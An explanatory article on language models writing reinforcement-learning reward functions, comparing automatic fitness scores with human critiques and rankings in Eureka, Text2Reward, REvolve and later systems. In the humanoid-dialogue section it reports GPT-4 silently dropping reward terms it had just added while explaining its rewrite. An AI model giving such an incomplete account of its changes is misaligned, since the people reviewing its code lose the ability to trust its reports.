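# Human feedback in place of a fitness score when language models evolve reward functions

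## How a language model searches for a reward function and what the fitness score does

Reward design is the step in reinforcement learning where someone decides which behaviour should earn points. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error using only these points, so a badly chosen reward tends to produce a badly behaved robot. Since 2023 researchers have passed much of this work to large language models. The model writes the reward as a short program, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model rewrites the program based on how the training went. Good attempts are usually told from bad ones by a formula called the fitness score. In some versions people do part of this judging by commenting on videos of the robot, choosing between two videos, or correcting the robot while it moves.

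### A humanoid that has to learn to run

The agent is what learns. A common test case is a simulated humanoid in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator from NVIDIA. At every time step the simulator passes the agent 108 numbers, including the height of the torso, its velocity, the joint angles and the contact forces, and the agent returns 21 numbers that drive its joints. The policy is the rule that turns the 108 numbers into the 21, and in practice it is a neural network. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, which people usually watch as video.

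A reward function gives a number for each step of the run, depending on the state of the world and the agent's action. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. For running, the simplest reward would be one point for crossing a finish line and nothing otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and the policy learns almost nothing from it, because an untrained humanoid falls over long before the line and gets zero whatever it does. A shaped reward, also called a dense reward, gives points along the way for forward speed and staying upright, and deducts points for wasted effort. As Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text2Reward*, a shaped reward written as code can even take a different form at different moments of the task.

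Shaped rewards are hard to get right by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners designed their rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% considered the result sub-optimal.

### The reward design problem

The people who automate this work start from a formal statement called the reward design problem, which Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, credit to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. It has four parts, ⟨M, ℛ, π, F⟩. M is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule for which state follows which. It is the simulator with the reward taken out. ℛ is the space of all reward functions, and picking one function R from it turns M into a complete learning problem. π is the policy that a fixed learning algorithm, call it A, produces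 when it trains on R inside M. F is the fitness function, which takes a trained policy and returns one number. The aim is

R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all R in ℛ,

or in words, the reward function whose trained policy scores highest on F.

One optimisation runs inside another. In the inner one, the algorithm changes the policy to collect more of R and does not use F. In the outer one, a search changes R to increase F. For the humanoid, F is the distance gained from one step to the next, which amounts to forward speed. For a robot arm opening a cabinet in the same benchmark, F is 1 if the door has moved past a threshold and 0 otherwise.

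Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, give the usual reason for not training on F directly, which is that a task's own metric, such as success rate, is too sparse to drive learning. Hazra and colleagues object that this leads to a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone able to write a good fitness measure could arguably write a good reward just as easily. The objection looks weak for the cabinet, because checking whether a door is open takes one line of code, while describing how to approach and pull the handle takes much more. It is much stronger for driving a car well, because no single line captures what "well" means.

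Ordinary optimisers are poorly suited to the outer search because the only way to learn F(A(R)) is to train a policy on R and measure it. Li and colleagues note that on robot-control tasks one such evaluation takes hours, and a full search takes hundreds. Methods that adjust numerical values can tune the constants in a reward program but cannot add a term to it. Evolution strategies assume a continuous space, while programs are discrete. Methods that fit a statistical model of the objective would need many full training runs before the model became useful. A language model can change the structure of the program, for example by dropping a term that does nothing or adding a penalty for falling.

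### Eureka's automatic loop

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built on GPT-4, is the best-known version of this search and the usual baseline for later systems. It takes a task description, the environment's source code and a fitness function, and returns a reward program.

For the humanoid, the description is a single phrase, "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". A script cuts the environment's code down to the part that computes the agent's observations. This shows GPT-4 which variables exist while keeping the prompt short and free of simulator internals. The rest of the prompt is general advice. GPT-4 must return each component of the reward separately, along with the total. Any component that passes through an exponential or similar transformation needs its own temperature, a constant that sets how steeply the component responds.

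GPT-4 uses this material to write 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but at least one will probably run, since all 16 would fail less than 3% of the time even if four in five programs crashed. In practice, the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment. Eureka then uses each working program to train one policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at settings that researchers had tuned for the benchmark's human-written reward. It scores each policy with F, keeps the program whose policy scored highest, and drops the rest.

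The surviving reward function goes back to GPT-4 with a reward reflection, which is text that software assembles from the training logs. The reflection lists the value of every reward component at ten points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the fitness score F and for how long each attempt lasted.

In one of the humanoid's reflections, at the second iteration, the reward had two components, the exponential of forward speed and the exponential of torso height. Over training, the speed component rose from 1.05 to 204.21, while the height component barely changed, from 3.26 to 3.27, and ended more than sixty times smaller. The fitness score F rose from −0.05 to a peak of 3.79. According to the prompt's standing advice, the algorithm cannot optimise a component as written if its values barely move, so GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting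 or discarding it. GPT-4 rescaled both components and added a penalty for energetic movement. With the new scaling, a humanoid running at 4 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres up would earn roughly 2.2 for speed and 1.1 for height. The next policy reached an F of 4.37.

Both of those scores come from single training runs, and several things in the reward changed at once, so the example is weak evidence that the reflection caused the gain. Ma and colleagues have better evidence from an ablation, a test in which they removed part of the system to see what it contributed. When they reduced the reflection to F's values alone, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks, measured against the experts' rewards, fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex bodies. They argue that the score fell because a single overall number does not show which component of the reward is at fault.

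GPT-4 then writes 16 new programs from the survivor, and the cycle repeats. Each run has five iterations, or 80 programs, and Eureka does five independent runs per task, for a total of 400 programs. Only the latest survivor and its reflection stay in the prompt, so each new batch is based on the best program from the previous batch, even when an earlier batch contained a better one. Eureka stores the best program so far separately and returns it at the end.

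Iteration seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues sampled 32 programs at once, as many as Eureka samples in two iterations, the best of them did worse than Eureka after its second iteration on both sets of tasks.

### Four jobs for one formula

Eureka's loop uses F in four places, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Selection. After each batch, F decides which program survives to become the parent of the next one.
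2. Guidance. F's values over the course of training go into the reflection, next to the component values, and so into the next rewrite.
3. The final pick. F decides which program Eureka returns, both within a run and across the five runs.
4. Measurement. F produces the numbers that the researchers publish.

To evaluate each final reward, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on it, took the highest fitness score F among ten checkpoints of each policy, and averaged the five values. Because F has a different scale on each of the nine Isaac Gym tasks, they converted those results into a human-normalised score, (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|, where "human" is the score of a policy trained on the expert's reward and "sparse" is the score of a policy trained on F itself. They report that Eureka beat the experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.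 Before averaging, they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few tasks gave very large values.

Eureka's final program was selected and evaluated with the same fitness score, F. It was chosen from hundreds of candidates because it scored well on F, while the experts' rewards went through no such selection in the experiment. Training five new policies filters out programs that won through one lucky run, but those policies are still scored with F, so this doesn't check whether a high F is what anybody wanted.

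Later systems have changed some of these uses of the fitness score and kept others. Li and colleagues changed how the search is guided. In a tree-based search on seven two-handed manipulation tasks, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither beat the best program so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so most of the information from the training runs went unused. Their system, ARBO, keeps the complete record and lets a language-model agent look through it with file tools before writing the next batch. On ten such tasks, they report a mean success rate 29.9% above the average of the methods they compared it with. F still scores every candidate, and the agent has no tool that can run the scorer or alter its records. *EvoNav* (2026), which covers robot navigation, also keeps automatic metrics and gives the language model their raw values instead of rankings, so that a rewrite can address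 a particular weakness.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) goes further and removes the hand-made metric. In its system, LEARN-Opt, language models write the evaluation signals from the task description and judge the candidate reward functions, with no human evaluator. The paper claims better policies than Eureka's.

A person can take over one of the fitness score's jobs and leave the rest to the formula. Hazra and colleagues allow for this in how they define the problem. The fitness function F traditionally maps rollouts to a number, but they redefine it to return both a number and text, so that human judgement can supply a score for selection and words for guidance. A rater (anyone who judges a policy's behaviour within the loop) can give feedback in three main forms.

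A critique is a rater's written comment on a rollout. It replaces the fitness score in guiding the language model's next reward function. In Text2Reward, the user watches a video after each round of training and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt. In a small side experiment with Eureka, human text replaced all of the reflection.

In a comparison, a rater chooses the better of two rollouts, or can call a tie in some studies. Enough comparisons produce a ranking, which can replace the fitness score in selection and in the final pick, as it does in REvolve.

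A correction is an instruction to change the behaviour on screen, such as "lift it higher". Corrections replace the fitness score in guiding the search and, in effect, in choosing the final reward function, since the person stops giving them when satisfied. Language to Rewards, a system from 2023, works this way. It can respond quickly because it uses model-predictive control instead of training a policy. This method plans a short sequence of actions using a model of the world, carries out the first action, then plans again.

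When researchers replace a fitness score with human feedback, the job they most often leave to a formula is measuring results. In REvolve, human raters decide which rewards survive, but Hazra and colleagues compare it with other methods by plotting a manual fitness score, a formula they wrote by hand. They also had a fresh group of raters rank the final policies. Xie and colleagues used the benchmarks' own success rates for their manipulation tasks. For six locomotion tasks, such as a one-legged robot doing a backflip, they had no expert-written reward to compare against, so they watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed among themselves which had succeeded.

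## When a person can judge behaviour that a formula cannot score

Hazra and colleagues use people instead of a fitness score for selection, the first of the score's four roles, and argue for this from three premises. A search over reward functions needs a way to rank the trained policies. For some tasks, a good fitness function F is as hard to write as a good reward, so requiring F first replaces one hard design problem with another. People can tell good behaviour from bad even when they cannot write down the difference.

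Eureka builds each batch of reward functions on one survivor from the previous batch, so something has to pick that survivor. This only requires judging which policy is better. A rater can do that by choosing between two videos, without giving either a score.

For the third premise, Hazra and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. His example was a face, which we can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. Similarly, a passenger can sense within minutes that a driver is nervous, but would struggle to express this in steering angles. People who recognise good behaviour may still disagree about it, however. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of ways to check robot tasks, cites a case in which three users checked 30 generated simulation tasks and passed 80%, 63% and 41% of them. The users may have had different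 pass marks, in which case asking them which of two videos is better would remove some of the disagreement.

The second premise is the contested one. Ma and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, defining F as a ground-truth fitness function that the designer can query. Someone has therefore already decided what success means, which took about one line of code for each of their 29 tasks. They acknowledge that F may not match what people want and that an open-ended task may have no F.

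The chicken-and-egg objection is the stronger claim that anyone who could write a good fitness function F could write a good reward just as easily. Hazra and colleagues argue this most strongly for autonomous driving and dexterous manipulation. But their paper includes a handwritten F for each of its three tasks, which they needed to run an automatic version of REvolve, and these formulas are a fair test of the premise.

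### A door, a run and a drive

In the manipulation task, a simulated five-fingered hand has 400 time steps to turn a handle and open a door. The formula is:

F = 75/70 − steps/700, if the door opens

F = 0, if it does not

Here "steps" is the number of time steps the hand took. Opening the door in 50 steps, which Hazra and colleagues treat as the fastest possible, gives 1, and opening it on the last permitted step gives 0.5.

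The shaped reward for the same simulated door is much more complicated. It has terms for the distance between palm and handle and for the squared difference between the hinge's angle and 1.57 radians (a right angle), plus a tiny penalty on joint speeds. It also gives bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the hinge passes 0.2, 1.0 and 1.35 radians. Each constant is someone's guess about what will help the hand learn. The second premise is false for this door, since F is easy to write and only the shaped reward is hard.

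In the running task a humanoid has to stay on its feet for 1,000 steps:

F = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀) / 1000, if it stays upright for all 1,000 steps

F = 0, if it falls earlier

Each v is the forward speed at one step, so F is the average speed of a humanoid that never falls. A humanoid that falls scores zero, whether it falls on step 999 or immediately. F is also easy to write, but it doesn't measure gait. A humanoid that lurches along at 5 metres per second with its arms flailing scores higher than one that runs smoothly at 4.9. When Ma and colleagues showed 20 users pairs of running humanoids, a large majority preferred the one with the steadier gait, although it was slower.

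A longer formula can capture some of the behaviour that a simple one misses. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets a criterion for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The robot must last the full 16 seconds, keep its body at least 0.31 metres high and average at least 0.50 metres per second. From the first second onwards, it must also stay close to upright and keep facing roughly the right way. A policy passes if at least 16 of 20 test runs meet every condition. These conditions rule out a robot that travels on its side or wanders off course. They don't specify how the legs should move, so two robots that pass all 20 runs score the same, however different they look.

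Driving has the longest formula. With v for the car's speed and d for its distance from the next point on the intended path, Hazra and colleagues define:

F = −1, after a collision

F = a speed penalty, if v is below 2.5 or above 15 metres per second

F = a distance penalty, if d is more than 4 metres

F = (speed score + distance score) / 2, otherwise

They explain the two penalties in words, as a speed score or a distance score of zero. The speed score is 1 between 8.0 and 11.5 metres per second. Their formula appears to lower it linearly outside that range, to 0 when the car is 3.5 metres per second too slow or too fast. The distance score is 1 up to half a metre from the path and falls to 0 at one metre.

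A car that keeps to the path at 7 metres per second gets a speed score of 0.71 and an F of 0.86. A car that stays within half a metre of the path at 10 metres per second, but constantly twitches its steering wheel, gets an F of 1. Most passengers would probably choose the first car.

The driving formula covers part of what matters, and the missing part is easier to put into words than Polanyi's remark suggests. Hazra and colleagues already had a formula for smooth steering. Their expert-designed baseline reward includes a penalty of half the standard deviation of the last four steering actions, but they left it out of F. It is harder to say how much speed a driver should give up for smoothness, or what a considerate driver does at a junction.

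That same baseline is evidence that a good reward can be hard to design even with a good F, a sensible list of terms and a grid search over their weights. The expert reward adds up four terms, for position, smoothness, speed and distance to the object ahead. Hazra and colleagues tried 17 sets of weights for those terms and scored the resulting policies with F. The scores ran from 0.256 to 0.653, and equal weights gave 0.603. Some of that spread may be luck, since training runs vary.

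The argument can hold without the strong claim, as long as there are tasks where every F that people manage to write leaves out something they care about. Running and driving are such tasks. But the paper uses these same formulas to plot its main comparison between methods, and the more F leaves out, the less those plots can show about what people wanted.

### What stayed in the prompt

Even with raters doing the ranking, Hazra and colleagues had to describe the task to GPT-4, and they did so in detail. For driving, they asked for a car that completes 1,000 steps without crashing, drives smoothly, holds a speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, avoids standing still and stays as close as possible to the centre of the road.

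The best reward function from the version with human feedback has five components: a collision penalty, an inactivity penalty, a speed term built around the band from 9.0 to 10.5, a term for closeness to the centre of the road and a term for steady steering. Each corresponds to a phrase in the prompt, so these goals were set before anyone had watched a video. The raters' judgements affected which version of the terms survived.

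The goal in the door prompt is likewise to open the door as fast as possible, which is what F measures. In the running prompt, Hazra and colleagues gave a permitted range for the height of the torso, said that speed measures success, and added that the movement "should be more human like". That phrase is the paper's best case for using human raters, because F doesn't measure it and the prompt doesn't define it, so the people watching had to decide what it meant.

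In REvolve, people took over the ranking, while much of the specification stayed in the prompt. This change is smaller than the talk of tacit knowledge suggests, but it is useful because a prompt can list five goals without specifying how to trade them off. A rater makes that trade-off every time they choose which of two cars drives better.

### Letting the language model write the success function

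Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, suggest that if people can describe a goal well enough for GPT-4 to write a reward, GPT-4 may be able to write F as well, so that nobody has to watch the behaviour. One person writes the task description and another writes the success function (code that returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise), and the two can conflict. For example, in the descriptions that Ma and colleagues took from their benchmark, the one for DoorOpenInward asks for an open door to be closed, and the one for DoorCloseInward asks for a closed door to be opened.

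Heng and colleagues use a second GPT-4, in a separate conversation from the one that writes rewards, to reconcile the task description with the success function. If a task has no success function, the second GPT-4 writes one. It receives the task description, the environment's code, and, as an example, the description and success function of another task in the same environment. The first GPT-4 never receives the resulting code, so it cannot tailor a reward to that code.

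The paper describes the success function that GPT-4 writes as "expert-level", but its experiments do not compare GPT-4's success functions with an expert's. All 20 tasks come from a benchmark that already has success functions, and the paper reports the success rates of trained policies. Its method beat Eureka on nine tasks, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six.

Later work gives some indirect evidence. *SEES* (2026) trains simulated household robots on the skills they most often fail at. A language model writes the success check for each skill from the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the documentation of the simulator's functions. On 900 recorded runs, its checks agreed with the benchmark's official ones 95.9% of the time. All of the roughly 37 disagreements were on five of the 18 tasks.

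*RoboLab* (2026) is a benchmark in which a language model generates both the tasks and the conditions for finishing them. Its mean alignment score is 0.91, and 76% of tasks are fully aligned. Tasks that depend on colour scored lowest, at 0.81. The generator used only 29% of the available types of check, which may have kept the scores high, and a person must still review the tasks.

The success checks built into benchmarks can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One check counted a bottle as placed in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table. So even when F seems easy to define, it is worth watching some videos before relying on it.

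Systems also vary in how much of the specification they leave to the language model. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model has to write success and failure conditions, but the prompt already describes both, including the geometry of the task. The model helps by turning a person's specification into code, but the person still had to know what success was. In *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), which builds simulated laboratory tasks, one agent writes the success conditions without seeing the program that another agent writes to carry out the task, so it cannot copy that program's mistakes into the test.

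This is encouraging for tasks involving doors, bowls and bottles, where the simulator can report success. It is much weaker evidence about running like a human or driving considerately. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both and might write a decent first formula, but neither Heng and colleagues nor the later papers test one on that kind of task. Somebody would still have to show people videos to check the formula against their preferences.

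### A test for a new task

A fairly easy way to find out whether a new task needs raters is to start with the shortest fitness function F that seems right and look for a rollout that would score well but still be bad. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands pour water, simulated with small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. F is 1 whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so a policy that holds the spout there without pouring would get full marks. Counting the balls in the bucket would fix this, so the task needs a better formula rather than raters.

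Once the fitness score F has been repaired, a designer can show a few people pairs of rollouts that score about the same and ask each person separately which is better and why. If the reason is something the simulator records, such as spilled balls, the designer can add it to F and repeat the test. Human ratings are worth collecting when people consistently agree on the better rollout but cannot put the reason into a formula, or can name the reasons but not how to weigh them. If they keep disagreeing, a ranking based on their choices will mostly reflect who did the rating.

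## Written critiques of rollouts in Text2Reward and Eureka

When critiques guide the search, the language model gets the rater's comment along with the reward code behind the policy on video, and writes new code. One round of the loop is

R′ = LLM(task, R, c)

where R is the current reward function, c is the comment on a rollout of the policy trained on R, and R′ is the rewrite. The fitness score F has no place in the formula.

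A comment such as "the torso is too low" identifies a problem for the model to fix, but it doesn't show whether R′ is better than R, or whether this runner is better than another. With one comment on each of 16 policies, someone would still have to decide which reward function to keep. In Text2Reward and Eureka's experiment with human feedback, nobody picks a winner from a batch, so each rewrite replaces the code before it. REvolve collects short comments too, through checkboxes, but its raters also choose between policies, and the ranking is based on those choices.

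### Stacking a cube

Text2Reward puts the user's comment on each round's video into a template, along with the old reward code and a description of what the user saw. The template ends with an instruction to GPT-4 to "re-imagine which steps are missed or wrong" and write improved code. A learning algorithm then trains a new policy on that code. On ManiSkill2, the robot-arm benchmark that includes the cube task, training one policy took between half an hour and ten hours, so a user could wait up to ten hours to see the effect of a comment.

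Xie and colleagues describe two situations in which a comment helps. In the first, a user asks a robot to open a cabinet, sees it pulling on the edge of the door, and writes "use the door handles". This comment narrows the goal, because either method opens the cabinet. In the second, a user asks a robot to clean up a desk, which is hard to learn all at once, and explains that it should pick up the items and store them in the drawer. This comment keeps the goal the same and adds the intermediate steps. Each of their two experiments covers one of these situations.

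The Stack Cube example is about missing steps. A simulated arm has to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another cube and let go, leaving it still. Xie and colleagues chose this task because GPT-4 could not reliably write a working reward for it in one attempt. GPT-4 first wrote three reward programs zero-shot, from a prompt containing only the task and a description of the environment. It wrote three more few-shot, from a prompt that also contained one worked example, the reward code for the most similar task in a library. Xie and colleagues then gave two rounds of comments.

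With the few-shot programs, the success rate rose from zero to nearly one and training converged faster. The zero-shot programs improved less. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the starting code, and suggest that the model could write a reward for each stage first and fill in the detailed terms later. Their explanation is plausible because, on easier tasks in the same benchmark, few-shot programs tended to separate approaching, grasping and lifting with conditional statements, while zero-shot programs added everything into one sum. A remark like "it never lets go of the cube" is probably easier to act on when the code already has a separate branch for each stage.

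The experiment is small, with three starting programs of each type on one task. It also has no control in which GPT-4 rewrote its code without a comment. Because GPT-4's sampling was partly random, a second and third attempt would have produced different code even without comments. Retries alone can't easily explain a jump from zero to nearly one on a task chosen because single attempts failed, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the content of the comments.

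Xie and colleagues wrote the Text2Reward critiques themselves, under the rule that the user sees the rollout video and the learning curve but no code. They argue that giving feedback this way opens reward design to people with no background in programming or reinforcement learning. Their own feedback can't confirm that, since someone who has read dozens of GPT-4's reward programs can guess what is missing from one without looking at it.

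Xie and colleagues don't specify what the user's learning curve plotted, but the Stack Cube curves they published plot the success rate measured by the benchmark. If the user saw the same thing, they still had access to the fitness score F. A line stuck at zero would show that the policy had failed, and the user would need the video only to see where. The user would then be diagnosing a failure that a formula had already detected. The natural comparison is with an automatic report on the training run, like Eureka's reward reflection, but Xie and colleagues didn't run it.

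### Which way up a robot lies

The other experiment used an unclear goal. The instruction for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was "Control the Ant to lie down", which does not specify which side should face the floor. With the first policy, the robot lay down the wrong way for the user. After one sentence of feedback, "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", GPT-4 wrote new code, and the resulting policy made the robot lie the right way.

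Taken literally, both halves of that sentence describe the same posture, because a robot on its back has its top down and its bottom up. The feedback still worked, perhaps because there were only two options, and once the model knows how the robot is lying and that this is wrong, only one remains. Preferences about gait or driving style have many more alternatives, and one sentence will rarely specify them.

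Ant Lie Down is still the better argument for human feedback. Xie and colleagues had to judge this locomotion task by eye, and in a separate test without feedback they counted 98 of 100 rollouts as successes. So a policy can follow the instruction almost every time and still not do what a particular user had in mind, which only becomes clear once that user sees it.

### Four comments on a humanoid

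The experiment in Eureka goes further by removing the fitness score from the search. Ma and colleagues wanted a humanoid that runs with a natural gait, which they considered hard to express as a formula. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and it received a person's comment in place of the reward reflection, so it no longer had any training statistics. The task was still to make the humanoid run as fast as possible.

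GPT-4's first reward function gave points for forward speed and deducted them for energy use, joints at the end of their range, and falling. After training, the person reported that "the learned behavior resembles forward squat jump" and asked for forward running.

GPT-4 kept the old terms and added three: a reward for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a reward for an upright torso. The next policy walked like a duck. The person acknowledged that its legs alternated but said its torso was very low. The low torso can be traced to the reward code. The "upright" term and the test for a fall both measured how far the torso leaned, and the fall test applied only beyond a tilt of roughly 41 degrees. Neither depended on height, so a humanoid squatting with a straight back received the full "upright" reward.

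In the third version, GPT-4 doubled the weight on the upright term, which could not have fixed the problem by itself. It also added torso height as a reward and replaced most of the reward with −1 whenever that height was below one metre. The new policy hopped on one foot, and the person asked again for upright running.

GPT-4 responded by adding a penalty for not using both legs equally and another for rotating quickly. It also dropped both height terms it had just added, without mentioning this in its explanation. The fourth comment pointed out that the penalty for a low torso was missing and asked GPT-4 to put it back. The fifth version, the last in the dialogue, restored the penalty but not the height reward.

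The fourth comment mentions a line that had disappeared from the program. A video cannot show this, so the person must have been reading GPT-4's replies, which Text2Reward's users could not do. Ma and colleagues, who seem to have written the comments themselves, say they kept them as colloquial as possible so that writing them would not require expertise. This is true of the first three, but the fourth required following the code from one version to the next.

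A loop that runs on comments alone also loses a safeguard against bad rewrites. In automatic Eureka, a rewrite that lowers F cannot replace the best program so far, but in the humanoid dialogue the only safeguard was the person's memory of the previous version.

Some of the new reward terms did not compute what their labels described. For example, GPT-4's penalty for "both feet off the ground" checks whether the numbers at positions 54 and 55 (counting from zero) of the humanoid's 108-number observation are exactly zero. According to the observation code in Eureka's prompt, those numbers are the forces at the first two joints, which would hardly ever be exactly zero, whatever the feet were doing. The readings from the separate force sensors start at position 75.

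The term for "alternating leg movements" is the absolute difference between the numbers at positions 12 and 13, the first two joint angles. The observation code doesn't name the joints, so GPT-4 was guessing that they belonged to the legs. Even if they did, the term would reward the difference between them, whether or not they alternated. A humanoid that kept one leg in front of the other would get as much reward from it as one that ran, which would fit the hopping in round three. The later penalty for unequal leg use measures how far the sum of the same two angles is from 1. Together, the two terms give the most reward when one joint is at the end of its range and the other is at or below its midpoint, which is a fixed pose.

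The person was right that the legs had started to alternate, but this term is unlikely to be the reason. Each round also retrained the policy, and a humanoid with a strong incentive for speed can learn to alternate its legs without such a term. Someone who comments on videos can tell whether the behaviour improved but is unlikely to notice that a term is connected to the wrong sensor. A faulty term can therefore remain in the reward function through every round, as these did.

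Another experiment in the Eureka paper suggests why plain comments can help anyway. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started the automatic loop with a reward written by an expert. Eureka then did better than both the expert's reward and Eureka without it on every task they tried, even where the expert's reward was poor. On a task where two hands pass an object from palm to palm, success rose from 0.33 with the expert's reward to 0.64. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward out of them. A person writing a critique only has to name the variable. "The torso is very low" does this, and GPT-4 found the right number for the torso, though it picked the wrong number for the feet.

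### Twenty viewers and a slower runner

To evaluate the result of this dialogue, Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos of running humanoids in random order and asked which they preferred. One humanoid had been trained with the comments, and the other on the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. The students were graduates and undergraduates who had not worked on the project, and their knowledge of reinforcement learning varied widely.

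Fifteen people chose the humanoid trained with comments, and five chose the other. The one trained with comments was about 26% slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 against 7.53.

If the viewers had been indifferent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But all 20 people judged the same pair of policies, so their votes cover only one trial of the method. These votes do not show whether a second dialogue with a different commenter would have produced a better or worse gait.

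The comparison also changes more than one thing at a time. The automatic search tried hundreds of reward programs and always kept the fastest runner, while the dialogue produced five programs. A humanoid pushed less hard towards speed might look steadier for that reason alone. A better comparison would have used an automatically trained runner with a speed of about 5.6. If viewers still preferred the runner trained with comments, the preference could be attributed to the comments.

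The task was to run as fast as possible, but F measured only speed. Squat jumping, waddling and hopping on one foot can all cover ground quickly, though most people would not call them running. In their first three comments, the viewers corrected the goal rather than departing from it, because they enforced the instruction's existing requirement to run.

The lost speed is harder to defend. The paper reports only that viewers were asked which video they preferred, and doesn't mention telling them that the aim was speed. Their votes support the claim that the slower runner looks better, but not that it better meets the goal of running "as fast as possible", and an engineer who needed the speed would have good reason to reject it. Ma and colleagues describe the new gait as safer and more stable, "as instructed by the human", but none of the four comments mentions safety or stability. The person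 asked for running and an upright posture, and nobody decided how much speed to give up for that.

Asking viewers two questions would have separated these issues: which humanoid is really running, and which one they would pick for a race. If the slower humanoid won only on the first question, the right fix would be to keep F and add a gait requirement.

### Comments inside a larger search

In both Text2Reward and Eureka, the person commented on whatever policy came next, so a poor rewrite wasted a whole round. A later system trains several candidates and has a model choose which one should get a comment. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* to train agents for a car-racing video game. (This is Michel Ma, not the Ma of the Eureka paper.) They assumed that no fitness score was available during the search and deliberately gave a vague task: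 win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and a filter keeps the five that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier preferences to do comfortably better than chance and a run collected at most 40. The system then trains an agent on each of the five, and GPT-4.1 compares every pair using video and driving data. A statistical model turns GPT-4.1's choices into a ranking. A person watches only the winner and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt along with the winner's reward code and training record.

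Michel Ma and colleagues ran this system ten times, and two reduced versions ten times each. One reduced version trained a single reward function per round, as Text2Reward does. The other kept the full search but had a language model write the comments. A finished agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with the reward for GT Sophy, Sony AI's champion-level racing agent.

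| Version | Reward functions trained per round | Who wrote the comments | Valid agents | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | one of the authors | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Text2Reward version | 1 | one of the authors | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human feedback | 5 | a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This is much better evidence for critiques than either founding study offers, because the full system and the version without human feedback differ only in who wrote the comments. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as ten valid agents against three, but it could easily produce ten against eight. For clean racing, the human comments therefore seem to have mattered more than the wider search. The counts for beating GT Sophy are too small to distinguish the three versions.

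Eureka's appendix proposed that models that can interpret video might one day write the comments. The last row of the table is an early test of a similar idea, and the result is discouraging. Michel Ma and colleagues think the agents without human feedback failed mostly by exceeding the limits on collisions and time off the track. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by late 2026, so the gap between them and a human commenter is the result here most likely to have changed.

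The human comments again came from an author, who knew the game and may well have known how the final races would be scored. Ten other people familiar with Gran Turismo only labelled pairs of agents, as a check on GPT-4.1's choices. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. That supports using a model to pick the winner, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary player's comments would have produced ten valid agents.

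### Good, vague and mistaken comments

If ordinary users write the comments, their quality will vary, and *PCGRLLM* (2025) shows that this can matter. It compares specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback on reward code for agents that generate game content. The generic feedback gave high-level advice, such as minor parameter changes, with no direct connection to what the agent had produced. It helped a little, and specific feedback helped more. For the humanoid, this would mean that "hopping on one foot" helps the model more than "not quite right, try adjusting the weights", but someone has to look closely at the rollout to write the more specific comment.

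A comment can also be specific and wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed the system in *M3HF* for this case. Their agents are cooks who prepare salads together in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked. A reward for the task already exists, but the agents learn slowly from it. Training pauses at most five times so that a person can watch rollouts and comment on them.

GPT-4 had a free hand with the humanoid's reward code. In *M3HF*, the language model first works out which cook a comment is about, then picks a ready-made reward template and fills in the blanks. When someone writes that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, the model chooses the distance template. The red chef then gets the extra reward

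R = −‖position of red chef − position of onion‖

so it loses fewer points the closer it is to the onion. The new term joins the existing reward with a weight of its own. That weight decays over time and also changes with the team's measured performance, so a bad suggestion loses influence.

This protects the agents from bad advice, which the humanoid dialogue could not do, but it requires a performance measure to judge the advice against, which a cooking game has. For a humanoid that should run naturally, the measure would be speed, and a system that weighted comments by speed might well have discounted the ones that 15 of the 20 viewers ended up agreeing with. The templates are also limited to distances, actions and the status of objects, and none of them seems to fit a comment like "this looks like a duck".

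Researchers still use the same routine with current models, and not only for rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes an advice policy, a program that chooses the agent's actions directly. The researchers watch it run, and if it fails the task or behaves oddly, they describe the failure in plain language and ask for a new version. The program needs no training, so they can see the effect of a comment as soon as they run the new version. With reward code, a change in behaviour may come from the comment, an unrelated edit or random variation between training runs.

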